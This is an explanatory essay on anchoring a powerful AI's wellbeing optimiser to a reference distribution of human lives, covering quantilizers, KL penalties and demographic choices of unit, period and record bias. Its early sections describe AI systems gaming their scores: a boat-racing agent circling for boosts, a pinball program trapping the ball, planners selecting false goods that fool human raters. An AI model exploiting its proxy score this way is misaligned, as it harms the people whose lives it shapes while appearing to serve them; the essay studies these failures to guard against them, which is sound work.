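# Whose lives and which eras should define the reference distribution for human flourishing

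## Why an AI might be tied to the record of human lives

A reference distribution for human flourishing is a collection of human lives, with a weight on each, that designers could use to limit what a powerful AI system brings about. The idea comes from AI safety, the study of how to keep capable AI systems from causing harm. Engineers can train a model to score how well people's lives are going, but a capable system given the job of raising that score may find futures that score very well and are terrible to live in. One proposed defence is to keep the system close to the range of lives that people have actually lived, which requires someone to decide whose lives count, from which periods, and how heavily.

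No project appears to have built such a collection for an AI. The theory behind the proposal deals with actions, game-playing programs and language models, and its extension to whole human lives is untested.

### A good judge of ordinary lives

Suppose a team gathers descriptions of a hundred thousand lives, asks people to rate how well each one went for the person living it, and trains a model, called a wellbeing classifier, to predict the ratings. Given a new but similar life, such as that of a nurse in Lyon or a retired miner with bad lungs, the classifier would probably give about the same rating as people would. Machine learning works well here because the new cases resemble the ones the classifier was trained on.

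If the classifier is connected to a planner that generates millions of candidate futures, scores each one and carries out the one with the highest score, the planner will partly be selecting for the classifier's mistakes. This is because an overrated future is more likely to come out on top than a correctly rated one.

How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, gives a mild case. Suppose true quality varies between candidates with a standard deviation of 1, and a coin toss decides whether each candidate's score is 10 above or 10 below its true quality. Out of a thousand candidates, the one with the highest score will be one that had 10 added, so the planner will greatly overestimate it. But it will also be the best of the five hundred or so candidates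 that had 10 added, with a true quality around 3 standard deviations above average, so the planner still ends up with something good.

Their more frightening case is "extremal Goodhart", named after Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In this case, the search leaves the range in which higher scores went with better lives. The classifier's training data included no one who had been sedated by doctors into permanent contentment and reported perfect satisfaction every morning. Such a life is off-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the training data, so nobody has tested the classifier's judgement on it. If the classifier scores it near the top, it is a false good, a life that scores as good but is bad in ways the score misses. A search that finds and chooses such outcomes is exploiting the classifier. A weak search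 may give no warning of the problem because it never reaches them.

Simple systems do this already. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects examples, including a program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling forever to hit a single boost, and simulated creatures, evolved to walk fast, that grew large legs and fell over. A wellbeing classifier would be much less crude than those scores, but a theoretical result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) suggests that refinement alone won't be enough. In the paper's model, unless the proxy reward takes an astronomical number of bits to specify, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes it brings about catastrophe, a worse outcome than if it had acted with no information about the reward.

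### The dispute about faces

Not everyone expects false goods to be a serious problem. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI poses an existential risk, and it disputes the claim that human value is fragile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had argued that leaving one component out of a description of human values could ruin the result. Without boredom, for example, the preferred future might be a single perfect moment on repeat. Grace answered that faces could be called fragile on the same grounds, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet software that learns from photographs and generates new faces almost never forgets the nose, though she did once see a face made of neon green goo. An adult writing down values from memory may forget boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory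 may forget the nose. A model trained on many examples makes smaller errors, and Grace expected more data to reduce them further.

Critics commenting on her post objected that she had looked at the wrong kind of model. A face generator produces a typical face, while a planner optimizes a score. The matching experiment would be to take a model that scores how face-like a picture is and search for the picture with the highest score, which they expected to look barely human. A defender of the analogy replied that a face generator's single most probable face is still an ordinary person's. One critic answered that the most probable essay, under a model of what people write, would be about one word long. Anyone who wants an excellent essay has to search for quality, and so needs a measure of quality that stays accurate for the essays the search finds.

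The defender's better reply was that nobody has to search on quality alone. Some image generators combine a model of what pictures generally look like with a second model that estimates whether a picture fits a prompt. They sample from the overall distribution of pictures, on the condition that the result fits the prompt. A planner could sample from the overall distribution of futures in the same way, on the condition that the result is good.

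The exchange stayed informal, but Bayes' rule makes this point exact:

P(life | good) = P(life) × P(good | life) ÷ P(good)

The classifier gives P(good | life), which cannot exceed 1, so conditioning on goodness multiplies the probability of any life by at most 1/P(good). If the classifier counts one life in ten as good, then a kind of life that it wrongly rates as good, and that occurs once in a million lives, will come up on average at most ten times in a million draws, however high its score. A maximizer ignores P(life), so it can choose such a life however rare it is.

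The critics accepted that staying close to typical pictures keeps the results realistic, but objected that it sacrifices quality for typicality. With faces, little quality is lost, because ordinary collections of pictures contain many faces. One critic predicted that a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces would produce weird and nightmarish faces, if any, however hard one steered it. Good futures may be missing from the historical record, as faces are from that generator's training data. The same critic doubted that a better classifier would fix plain maximization, since a planner that searches hard enough can find an outcome that only looks good but would fool even a large group of careful human raters.

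Grace seems right that learned models need not leave out whole components of what they learn, but that doesn't make a classifier safe to maximize. Her analogy can be defended only if the calculation includes how often ordinary cases occur. Including this is already a form of anchoring, which means limiting an optimizer by penalizing or forbidding outcomes that are rare in the reference distribution. Designers can anchor a system mainly by capping how much likelier any outcome may become than it is in the reference distribution, or by penalizing the system for departing from that distribution.

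### A cap: the quantilizer

Jessica Taylor proposed the cap at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), under the name "quantilizer". MIRI's *New paper* describes an agent that starts from a distribution over actions, for instance actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. The agent sorts the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top few per cent.

When the rule is applied to lives, D(x) is the weight of life x in the reference distribution, and q is a chosen fraction between 0 and 1. The agent ranks all the lives by the classifier's score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that have a combined weight of q, and draws one of them at random in proportion to D(x). With q = 1, the agent imitates the reference distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer of the classifier's score over the lives in that distribution.

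The safety guarantee takes two lines. The lives that remain had a total weight of q and must now add up to 1, so each one's probability grows by a factor of 1/q. Writing Q(x) for the probability that the quantilizer picks x, this gives Q(x) ≤ D(x)/q for every life. (The inequality also covers the discarded lives, whose probability is zero, and the life on the boundary, which may keep only part of its weight.) Now let C(x) be the hidden cost of life x, the amount by which its score overstates how well it goes, and assume for the moment that C(x) is never negative. Then

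Σ Q(x) C(x) ≤ Σ [D(x)/q] C(x) = (1/q) × Σ D(x) C(x)

The expected hidden cost of the quantilizer's choice is at most 1/q times the average hidden cost in the reference. The designers therefore only need to trust the collection on average, and don't have to know which lives carry the cost.

In an invented example, 20 of 10,000 equally weighted lives are false goods with a hidden cost of 50 each, and the rest have none. The average hidden cost is 0.1. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws from the 1,000 highest scorers. In the worst case, these include all 20 false goods, so the chance of drawing one rises from 0.2% to 2%, and the expected hidden cost rises from 0.1 to 1. With q = 0.01, the worst case is a 20% chance and an expected hidden cost of 10. With q = 0.002, the agent draws from just 20 lives, all of which could be false goods, so the guarantee no longer excludes anything. Demski and Garrabrant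 run the calculation backwards, choosing a tolerable expected overestimate and dividing the average error of the reference by it to get q. In this example, a tolerance of 1 gives q = 0.1.

Under these assumptions, no other rule has a better worst case. If a strategy makes some life more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the record, the hidden cost may fall on exactly that life. Carey adds that a strategy's losses have no limit if it gives any probability to an action with zero weight in the demonstrations. A quantilizer therefore never picks a life the record lacks, and it would lose its guarantee if it did.

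The bound depends on the assumption that hidden harm is never negative, so it can fail if some lives are far better than their scores, such as decades of hardship spent on a cause that ended a famine. The average over the whole collection can then look fine because large hidden benefits in low-scoring lives offset large hidden harms in high-scoring ones, but a quantilizer discards the low-scoring lives. If hidden benefits have a ceiling, a weaker version of the bound still holds. Carey proves that if hidden value has no limit in either direction, only copying the reference unchanged carries any guarantee.

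The bound also applies only to a single draw. An agent that quantilizes each of n successive choices can make a sequence of choices up to (1/q)ⁿ times more likely than it is under the reference distribution. For three choices at q = 0.1, that is a factor of a thousand. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

There is little evidence on how well the method works. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt and colleagues, 2017) analyses a world in which some states give falsely high rewards. Its agent visits every state, then stays in one chosen at random from those whose observed reward passes a threshold. The agent's regret, the shortfall from the best it could have done, gets close to zero when corrupt states are a small fraction of the total, while two other agents have regret close to 1 under the same conditions.

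Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations and deliberately faulty scores. One score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, when the real aim was to stay up and travel. Another rewarded a car in a valley for being far to the right, when the aim was to finish quickly. In the third task, a pinball program could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Trained maximizers gamed all three scores, and the quantilizers beat them on the true measure. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the car task and on pinball, the one task where the theory offered a guarantee. They did clearly better only on the hopper, at q = 0.01. Carey points out that the programs had only a sample of demonstrations and only approximated the quantilizer rule. A system working from historical lives would have both problems.

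### A price: the KL penalty

The other form of anchoring is already routine in the training of language models. Kwa and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write what the system maximizes as

E[U(π)] − β · KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the distribution over outcomes that the system's behaviour produces, π₀ is the reference distribution and U is the score. The first term is the expected score, and it pulls the system towards whatever the classifier rates highly. The second term pulls it back. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far one distribution departs from another, and β sets the price per nat. The formula is

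KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(x) ln[π(x)/π₀(x)]

An outcome adds a lot to this sum when it is common under the system but rare in the reference. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes this as the cautious feature of KL, since other measures of distance can stay small even then. If the system can produce an outcome that has zero probability in the reference, the penalty is infinite.

A system that makes a one-in-a-million outcome certain departs from its reference by ln(1,000,000), about 13.8 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 departs by ln(10), about 2.3 nats. The system that does best under the penalty gives each outcome a probability proportional to π₀(x) · exp(U(x)/β). With β = 1, scoring 10 points higher than a rival multiplies an outcome's odds against that rival by about 22,000. A high enough score can make any outcome likely unless the reference rules it out entirely. If U is the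 logarithm of the classifier's P(good | life) and β is 1, the formula becomes Bayes' rule and gives the conditional sampling from the dispute about faces. Lowering β below 1 moves the system towards maximizing U.

The lack of an upper bound on the score matters most when the score has heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. If an outcome has a reference probability of one in a billion and an erroneous score of one million, raising its probability to one in a thousand adds only about 0.013 nats of KL divergence but raises the expected score by 1,000. In a toy model by Kwa and colleagues, a system can adjust the true quality of its responses, how often it exploits the score and how severely. Under a fixed KL limit, it gets a higher expected score by exploiting the score more severely while either doing so less often or lowering the quality of its other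 responses. They note that a bounded score prevents this. A wellbeing classifier whose output runs from 0 to 1 therefore avoids this particular failure, though a false good can still score 1 and be preferred whenever β is low.

Changing the measure of distance also helps. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence of order above 1, which is more sensitive to large increases in probability. Any fixed limit on this divergence prevents unbounded inflation of the score for a broad class of heavy tails. As the order goes to infinity, the divergence depends only on the largest factor by which any outcome has become more likely, which is the factor a quantilizer caps. For a reference set of human lives, the quantilizer seems the sounder of the two basic designs because its guarantee doesn't depend on how wrong the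 classifier's highest scores are. Both designs lose some of their protection when the reference is a learned imitation of the record rather than the record itself.

### What staying close costs

Anchoring puts rare outcomes out of reach, whether they are rare because they are monstrous or because nobody has achieved them yet. In 1750, no country had brought nearly all of its children through to adulthood. An AI anchored to the societies known at that date would have found it as hard to reach such a country as to reach an outcome that only seemed good, because it could go only by how common each outcome was. Loosening the anchor gives up this protection. To have a good chance of choosing an outcome with a weight of one in a billion, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion, and the bound then lets the hidden harm grow a billionfold.

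How much this matters depends on how much novelty a good future needs. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives some reason for optimism. In its model, an agent held softly to the policies that look best before it learns anything about the reward can improve on the status quo, even with a modest proxy. Arguably, the record also contains plenty to aim for. If everyone had a life drawn from the best tenth of those ever lived, most people would be far better off than they are, and no life would need to be unprecedented. But a world where everyone lived that well would be unprecedented, so whether the anchor permits it depends on whether the reference distribution consists of individual lives or whole societies.

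The people running the system would also not easily see when they had loosened the AI's tie to the record too far. Demski and Garrabrant describe the setting for acceptable risk as a knob that seems to improve performance as the danger grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. They also ask, but leave open, "Where do 'trusted' distributions come from?"

For a wellbeing classifier, the obvious source is the record of lives people have lived. Mathematically, such a collection is "trusted" if its average hidden cost, divided by q, is still tolerable. Whether a collection meets that standard depends on which lives it contains. The comfortable life of a slaveholder, for example, may score very well. Somebody has to decide whether to include it and how much weight to give it, and removing it also changes the bound.

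## Choosing the unit and the period

"The distribution of human lives" has no definite meaning until designers choose a unit and a period. The unit is what counts as a single entry, which could be a birth, an adult, a year of someone's life or a whole society. The period is when the entries come from, which could be all of history, the last two centuries or the present, counting either everyone alive now or only the societies that are best off. Designers have to make both choices before they can argue about the slaveholder, and these choices can determine whether an anchored AI is allowed to reduce child mortality.

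### What counts as one entry

In a hypothetical population, 45% of children die, at an average age of 2, and everyone else lives to 55. If each birth is an entry in the collection, 45% of the entries are children who died. If each adult is an entry, none are. If each year of life is an entry, a hundred births supply 90 years from the children who died and 3,025 from the people who grew up, so the children who died account for about 3% of the entries.

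Counting births gives every person the same weight, which is probably what most people mean by the range of human lives. In practice, though, a wellbeing classifier has little to assess in a life that lasted eleven days, and for most of history, lives that short would make up much of the collection.

Counting only adults leaves out people who died as children, and the remaining lives look more familiar than historical life expectancies suggest. According to Do the Math's *A lifetime ago* (2024), people who got past adolescence could expect to live to about 60 even when average life expectancy was around 30. But if the anchor includes only adults, whether every child survives or most die makes no difference to how a future is rated.

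Counting only people who reached old age still puts most of the weight on the past. The journalist Fred Pearce claimed in 2010 that half of everyone who ever reached 65 was still alive. Demographers led by Miguel Sánchez-Romero checked this in 2017 and got between 5.5% and 9.5%, as Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* recounts. A smaller share of people reached old age in the past, but so many more were born that they outnumber today's old people.

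The argument for counting years is that a long life contains more experience than a short one. Fabiano and Clare (2023) reason in *The scope of human experience* that 75 years of life typically hold three times as many experiences as 25. But a year is only part of a life, so a planner anchored to years could give someone a long run of excellent years that no actual person has lived through in that order, even though no single year would be unusual.

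Whole societies differ from the other units because some things that matter about them don't show up in any single life. A society can be made of ordinary lives and still have no children, or nobody to look after the old. Using societies as the unit catches this, but there aren't many of them. A reference of 200 equally weighted countries can't support a quantilizer with q below 0.005, since the top-scoring country alone holds that much weight. Neighbouring countries also copy one another, so 200 countries supply fewer than 200 independent examples. Whoever builds the reference must also decide whether Iceland gets the same weight as China.

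### The count of births

If each birth is an entry, an era's weight depends on how many people were born in it, and that number is unknown for most eras. The usual estimate comes from the Population Reference Bureau, a demographic research organisation. Its *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, by Toshiko Kaneda and Carl Haub, puts the total at about 117 billion births, with 6.8% of those people alive in 2022. Kaneda and Haub describe the work as part science and part art because no demographic data exist for more than 99% of the human past.

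They started with two people in 190,000 BCE, assumed that the population grew at a constant rate between each benchmark date and the next, and multiplied population by an assumed birth rate. That rate was 80 births a year per 1,000 people up to 1 CE.

Most of the argument is about the birth rate of 80 per 1,000. In a population of constant size, the birth rate equals 1 divided by life expectancy, so this rate implies an average life of 12.5 years. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), written for a website that tries to show what a typical human life was like, is the most detailed challenge to that figure. It cites census papyri from Roman Egypt, which suggest a life expectancy of 20 to 25 years, and skeletons from medieval Japan (24 years), Neolithic Czechia (28) and Ohio around 1100 (20). Life expectancy in recent foraging societies ranges from 21 to 37. With a life expectancy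 of 24 for farming populations, the birth rate falls to about 42 per 1,000 and the total number of people who have ever lived falls to 66 billion, with a plausible range of roughly 54 to 83 billion.

Fabiano and Clare had already objected to PRB's short lifespans, which they traced to an assumption that life expectancy rose in a straight line from prehistory to now. Archaeological evidence suggests that life expectancy fell when people took up farming.

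Scientific American published the opposite complaint, that 117 billion seems "far too small". The argument is thin. It rests on surprise that people alive today could make up 7% of everyone ever born, and the article's own recalculation, from an older PRB dataset that begins in 50,000 BCE, gives a lower total of 93 billion. A simpler method devised by school pupils gives more than 140 billion, but it badly overestimates exponentially growing populations because it takes the plain average of the populations at the start and end of each period. If a population grows at a constant rate from 5 million to 300 million over 8,000 years, its average is about 72 million, but the pupils' method gives 152 million.

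PRB's table, however, seems to undercount early births. It lists 1.1 billion between 50,000 and 8000 BCE, but at PRB's birth rate, the 2 million people it gives for the start of that period would have 160,000 births a year, or 6.7 billion over 42,000 years. Correcting this would raise PRB's total, but it wouldn't make the birth rate more plausible.

The lower count looks better supported. Its weakest part is the period before 10,000 BCE, for which each continent's population is more or less a guess from an AI model, but that period contributes only about 5% of births.

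For a reference distribution, the total number of births matters less than how they are spread over time. On PRB's figures, half of all births had happened by about 190 CE. Random Lives puts the midpoint around 1121, more than nine hundred years later, because it differs from PRB on ancient birth rates. The share of all people ever born who are alive now is about 7% on PRB's figures and nearly 13% on those of Random Lives.

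Counting years lived avoids most of this dispute, because the total for a century is the population summed over each of its years, whatever the birth rate. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The funnel of human experience* (2018) sums population this way and finds that half of all human experience came after 1309, and that 15% belongs to people now alive. Random Lives' population figures give a similar midpoint, around 1260, and a total of roughly 1.8 trillion years.

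Fabiano and Clare estimate 3.7 trillion years, and the gap seems to come from mixing two sets of assumptions. They multiplied PRB's birth counts, which are high because PRB assumed short lives, by life expectancies about twice as long as PRB assumed. For 8000 BCE to 1 CE, this gives 1.2 trillion years, which would require an average population of 150 million, about twice the average in PRB's own figures. Their 15% share for people now alive matches the earlier 15% only by coincidence, because it includes years those people have yet to live.

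### What a typical entry looks like

Random Lives is close to a small-scale version of a reference distribution drawn from all of history. The project drew 250 birth years and birthplaces in proportion to estimated births, took lifespans from life tables, and had a language model fill in the details and write each life as a short piece of fiction. Almost half the people in it die before the age of five, and most of the rest are subsistence farmers. Only 27 are still alive. The project suggests that the most common human life may be that of an Indian boy who died in infancy between 500 and 1500. Since people like him left no records, almost everything in his entry would be guesswork.

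Deaths in early childhood may have been slightly less common than this. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) gathers estimates from ancient Rome, medieval Japan, imperial China and many other places, and finds that about half of children died before 15, rather than before five. The average across 17 hunter-gatherer societies was 49%. In the mid-eighteenth century, the rate was 40% in Sweden and about 45% in France. The worldwide rate had fallen to a quarter by 1950 and is now about 4%, and in several countries it is around 0.3%.

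Most of the rise in life expectancy came after 1900, and most of the fall in extreme poverty came after 1950. World life expectancy was 28.5 years in 1800, 32 in 1900, 48 in 1950 and 73 in 2019, according to Fabiano and Clare's series. About three-quarters of the world lived in extreme poverty in 1820, according to research by the historian Michail Moatsos reported in Our World in Data's *Extreme poverty*. The share was still around 60% in 1950, the World Bank economist Mahler writes in *Extreme poverty*, and it is 10%, or 826 million people, in 2026, according to the UN Statistics Division's *No poverty*.

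The table uses the middle birth in each of the two longer periods to represent a typical entry. For the last two centuries, that birth falls in the mid-1950s, because more people have been born since 1950 than in the 150 years before.

| Period | Typical entry | Children who die before 15 | Life expectancy at birth | Extreme poverty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of history | Born around 1121 to subsistence farmers | About half | About 24 years for farmers, 30 for foragers | Not measured, and disputed |
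| Last two centuries | Born in the mid-1950s | About 25% | About 48 years | About 60% |
| People alive now | A birth at today's world rates | About 4% | About 73 years | 10% |
| Best-off societies now | A birth in a rich country | About 0.3% | Over 80 years | Close to zero |

Literacy has also improved. Before the nineteenth century, only a small minority of people in most societies could read, whereas nearly every adult in the best-off societies now can.

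The poverty column needs the most care because its definition of poverty changes between rows. Moatsos counted people who couldn't afford a tiny space to live, a little heating and enough food to avoid malnutrition. The 2026 figure covers people living on less than $3.00 a day at 2021 prices. The long-run series is based on household surveys only after 1981, and researchers reconstructed the earlier values from estimates of national income and inequality, as Our World in Data's *Share of population living in extreme poverty* (2023) explains.

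The first row has no poverty figure because scholars disagree about whether the 1820 figure applies to earlier times. Our World in Data has held that the vast majority of people lived in what we would call extreme poverty for thousands of years before industry. *Extreme poverty isn't natural, it's created*, by the anthropologist Hickel, rejects the idea that this was humanity's natural condition. If that is right, the 1820 figure can't be used to describe lives in 1121.

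The third row also has a problem, because a collection of the people alive now would contain no finished lives. A woman of 30 may have fifty good years ahead of her or a terrible decade, and a classifier that rates her life today rates only the first part of it. The collection would also leave out people born in the same year as her who died as children. The row therefore describes a newborn at today's rates, whose life expectancy is a projection that assumes something about future death rates.

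### What it costs to save children

Suppose that 45% of children die in the reference distribution, as in eighteenth-century France, and that a planner is considering a future in which 4% do.

The first possible unit is a single life. A child in the reference survives with probability 0.55. A system that always picks a surviving child raises that probability to 1, a factor of 1/0.55, or about 1.8. A quantilizer with q = 0.55 could do this, and the bound on hidden harm would grow by the same small factor. The KL divergence from the reference would be ln(1.8), about 0.6 nats.

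For a whole population, the system has to compare two distributions of deaths. The divergence per child is

0.04 × ln(0.04/0.45) + 0.96 × ln(0.96/0.55) ≈ −0.097 + 0.535 ≈ 0.438 nats

The first term is negative because deaths are rarer than in the reference, and the second is positive because survival is more common. If the children's deaths are independent, their divergences add up to about 438 nats for a thousand children, compared with only 13.8 nats for making a one-in-a-million outcome certain. Under the reference, the chance that 40 or fewer of a thousand children die is below 1 in 10¹⁹⁰, so a quantilizer loose enough to choose such a future would have no useful guarantee.

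By this anchor, the end of mass child mortality is therefore highly abnormal, although it happened in most of the world within one lifetime.

The amount per child is similar in both cases, at 0.6 and 0.44 nats. Anchoring life by life applies a separate limit to each child, while anchoring whole populations adds the amounts together and applies one limit to the total.

Anchoring each life separately also permits changes that nobody wants. About half of newborns are boys, so guaranteeing that a child is a boy raises the probability of that outcome by a factor of about 2, hardly more than guaranteeing that the child survives. With q = 0.5 for each life, a planner could produce a world containing only boys. Each boy would be ordinary, but the society would die out with them. An anchor on whole populations blocks this because the change amounts to 693 nats per thousand children, but for the same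 reason it blocks guaranteeing that the children survive.

The problem comes from assuming that children's deaths are independent, which they are not. Children in the same society share harvests, epidemics, water supplies and doctors, so death rates differ between societies far more than chance would produce. A reference made of whole societies can preserve this pattern. On PRB's figures, about 3.05 billion of the 117 billion births, or 2.6%, occurred between 2000 and 2022. Suppose, generously, that all of them were in societies where 4% of children die, and that the reference stores them as whole societies. The penalty for a future that resembles those societies is then at most ln(1/0.026), or about 3.6 nats. It is the same for a thousand children or a billion, because the system is choosing a kind of society that is already in the reference. With the lower count of births in Random Lives,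 the penalty falls to about 3.1 nats.

Whole societies can therefore serve as the unit without ruling out low child mortality if the reference includes some societies that achieved it and the designers don't reduce the collection to an average death rate. A collection ending in 1900 would include no such societies. The average over all of history is close to 45%, so using it would bring back the 438 nats.

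### Long periods and recent ones

The case for a long period is that it contains more ways of living. People have lived as foragers for about 95% of the time the species has existed, but a collection that begins in 1820 includes almost none of those foragers. A planner might learn from their lives that people can do well with little property or without a state. The faults of old ways of living have also had time to emerge. A society that has kept an arrangement for a thousand years has probably experienced any harm that takes several generations to appear, whereas nobody yet knows how a lifetime of social media affects an 80-year-old.

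A long period doesn't by itself produce a varied reference distribution, because foragers account for 95% of the time but only about 5% of births. About 70% of all people ever born were born between 10,000 BCE and 1800, and most of them were farmers. If designers want foragers to have much influence, they have to give them extra weight or count societies instead of births.

The fact that a practice lasted doesn't show that it was good for people. For almost two thousand years, bloodletting was the most common procedure European surgeons performed, and Our World in Data describes it as painful, useless and harmful. Slavery lasted even longer. Fabiano and Clare estimate, very roughly, that nearly a quarter of all the years people have ever lived were spent in slavery.

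A long period also weakens the anchor where most people would want it to hold. If 45% of children die in the reference, the anchor does nothing to prevent a future in which 45% die, and only the classifier's score discourages it. If 4% die in the reference, the anchor penalizes a return to 45% by about 783 nats per thousand children, under the same independence assumption.

This is the best argument for recent periods, and it also applies to hunger and early widowhood. An anchor protects people from whatever is rare in the reference, so terrible things should be rare in the reference we choose.

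Recent periods also have better data, but the improvement is uneven. The United Nations has annual birth estimates from 1950, and Random Lives guesses that their global total is within 1% of the truth. But civil registration captures only 77% of births across 194 countries, according to an estimate cited in *Human Extinction* (2025), and Afghanistan last held a census in 1979. In March 2026, new survey data from Pakistan led the World Bank (2026) to raise its estimate of extreme poverty in a region stretching from North Africa to Pakistan. The estimate rose from 11.8% to 14.4%, an increase of 21 million people. Data are also scarcest where conditions are worst. Low-income countries had 31% of deaths under the age of five in 2024 but supply only 14% of the data points on child deaths, according to UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026).

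The present is more varied than the past, at least in child mortality. In pre-modern times, about half of children died wherever they were born. Now, under-five mortality is 57 times higher in the worst country than in the best, according to UNICEF. Our World in Data notes that this inequality between places is new. It is a disgrace, but it is useful for a reference made of societies because it gives a planner examples of both high and low child mortality, while ten thousand years of pre-modern societies provide examples only of high mortality.

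If societies are the unit, this evidence suggests that the last two centuries are a better period than all of history. They include societies from before and after the fall in child mortality, with tolerable birth counts throughout. The main drawback is losing the foragers, but designers could add a sample of them and be open about how much weight they gave it. Neither choosing a weight this way nor letting the birth rate of Neolithic farmers set the weights would be neutral.

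### What each generation takes as normal

The people who choose the reference period may treat the conditions of their own time as normal. In an eighteenth-century Bavarian village studied by the demographer John Knodel, married women had 5.6 children on average and saw almost three of them die. In Sweden today, the average woman experiences 0.006 child deaths, according to Our World in Data's *Parents losing their child*. If the villagers had drawn up a reference distribution from the lives around them, they would have counted the death of a child as an ordinary part of being a parent. Even caring parents would have done this, because they had never seen or heard of a place where things were different.

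Each generation measures change from the conditions it grew up with, which ecologists call a shifting baseline. Our World in Data notes that two centuries ago, people widely believed mass poverty was inevitable. This mistake is easy to repeat because conditions change slowly compared with a human life. As Our World in Data's *A history of global living conditions* describes, people who look only at their own lifetime can easily conclude that the world's rich and poor regions have always been where they are now.

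The same formula gives the penalty for an AI anchored to the present. Suppose the reference is today's world average, in which 4% of children die, and the planner is considering a future in which every country does as well as the best do now, at 0.3%. If deaths are independent, the penalty is about 30 nats per thousand children, and the reference gives such a result a probability of less than one in ten trillion. Designers who saw 4% as a triumph, which it is by historical standards, would have built an anchor that penalizes reducing child deaths further.

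Storing the reference as societies helps here too, since some countries already have a rate of 0.3%. It can't help with improvements that no society has made. Nobody can confidently say what those are, just as the Bavarian villagers couldn't have named antibiotics.

Choosing only the best-off societies would replace one baseline with another. Around 84% of people now live on less than $30 a day, roughly the poverty line in rich countries, so a reference drawn from those countries would make most of humanity's present circumstances count as unusual. That might be right, but it would also build in any mistakes that rich countries in the 2020s make without noticing, which their own people are badly placed to identify.

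A longer period gives some protection against this because it shows that conditions once thought permanent have changed. But a reference distribution contains lives and their weights, not the order in which the lives came. A collection in which half of the societies lose 45% of their children and half lose 4% looks the same whether the world is improving or getting worse. Designers who want an AI to take account of the direction of change have to supply that information separately, for example by revising the reference as conditions improve.

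## Finding and correcting for the people who left no records

Once designers have chosen a unit and a period, they know which people belong in the reference distribution, but most of those people left no records of their lives. A collection built from surviving records overrepresents people who could write, owned property, or came to the attention of someone who kept files. An AI anchored to that collection would stay close to those people's lives.

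### How a life drops out

Who left records depended first on survival and then on literacy. Roughly half of children died before 15, and most of them left at most a line in a burial register. Few of those who grew up were literate enough to write about themselves.

Property records partly make up for illiteracy, because tax collectors and heirs want to know who owns what. *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth) describes a project that extracts religious language and economic information from British wills made between 1300 and 1850. But people with nothing to leave had little reason to make a will, and married women seldom made one because English law gave husbands control of most of their wives' property until 1882. Some records also left out people's names because of their legal status. The United States censuses of 1850 and 1860 listed most enslaved people only by age, sex and colour,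 under their owner's name.

Records then have to last, and someone has to scan them. Papyrus keeps well in dry ground, so demographers have household census returns from Roman Egypt but not from Roman Gaul. Even scanned records can be left out for arbitrary reasons. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) assembled 3.1 billion words of Polish printed between 1800 and 1918. The Polish National Library holds the best press of the period, but its text server refused access when Kocur was collecting texts in summer 2026, so the collection includes none of its scans.

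The effects of these filters multiply. In an invented society, 60% of landowners' children reach adulthood, 80% of those learn to write, 10% of the writers write something about their lives, 20% of those texts survive, and libraries scan 50% of the surviving texts. For labourers' children, the corresponding figures are 50%, 10%, 2%, 5% and 20%. That leaves 480 scanned lives per 100,000 landowners' births and one per 100,000 labourers' births. The largest single disparity, in learning to write, is a factor of 8, but the five filters together produce a factor of 480.

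### Who is in the usual sources

The largest collection of historical individuals is probably the database of notable people that Morgane Laouenan and colleagues published in 2022. It combines Wikipedia biographies in several European languages with Wikidata and covers 2.29 million people, or about one in every 43,000 people who have ever lived, by their count. They measured one part of the skew by comparing language editions, and found that a third of the people are missing from the English Wikipedia, which favours the English-speaking world. That comparison can't identify people missing from every edition, who include nearly everyone from most of history. A wellbeing classifier would also learn little about how a person's life went from the dates, places and occupation in their entry.

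Genealogies cover families in more depth, but mostly families near the top of society. Neil Cummins, in *Lifespans of the European Elite, 800–1800* (2017), studied the age at death of 115,650 European nobles. Adult lifespans rose around 1400 and again around 1650, well before industrialization. Because the data include only nobles, they can't show whether the peasants on the same estates gained anything at either date. Cummins also counted only adults, so a fall in child deaths would not appear.

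*Childhood and Child Labour in the British Industrial Revolution* (2010), by Jane Humphries, draws on more than six hundred working-class autobiographies, all by men. To see how unusual the writers were, Humphries compared their fathers' occupations with estimates for the male workforce and found the two broadly similar. This check is good but limited, because it doesn't distinguish a weaver's son who became a union organiser with a story to tell from one who drank himself to death at 30.

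Emma Griffin drew on about 350 such autobiographies for *Liberty's Dawn* (2013) and reached a more cheerful conclusion than Humphries, who studied childhood and found an upsurge in child labour as industry grew. Griffin focused more on the boys' adult lives, when many found steadier work, better pay and more freedom than their fathers had known, although she thought women gained much less. The two books can both be right, so designers who store whole lives have to decide how to combine a bad childhood with a better adulthood, while those who store years can record each year separately.

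### When recruits got shorter

Height records are the clearest case of a source changing historians' view of whether life improved. Adult height partly reflects food and illness in childhood, and armies and prisons measured many men who left no other trace. In the United States, the average height of the men in these records fell over much of the nineteenth century while incomes were rising. Many economic historians concluded that industry and crowded cities had damaged people's health.

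Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz challenged this in *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle* (2017). They compared many earlier studies and found that the decline appears mainly in self-selected samples of men, such as army volunteers.

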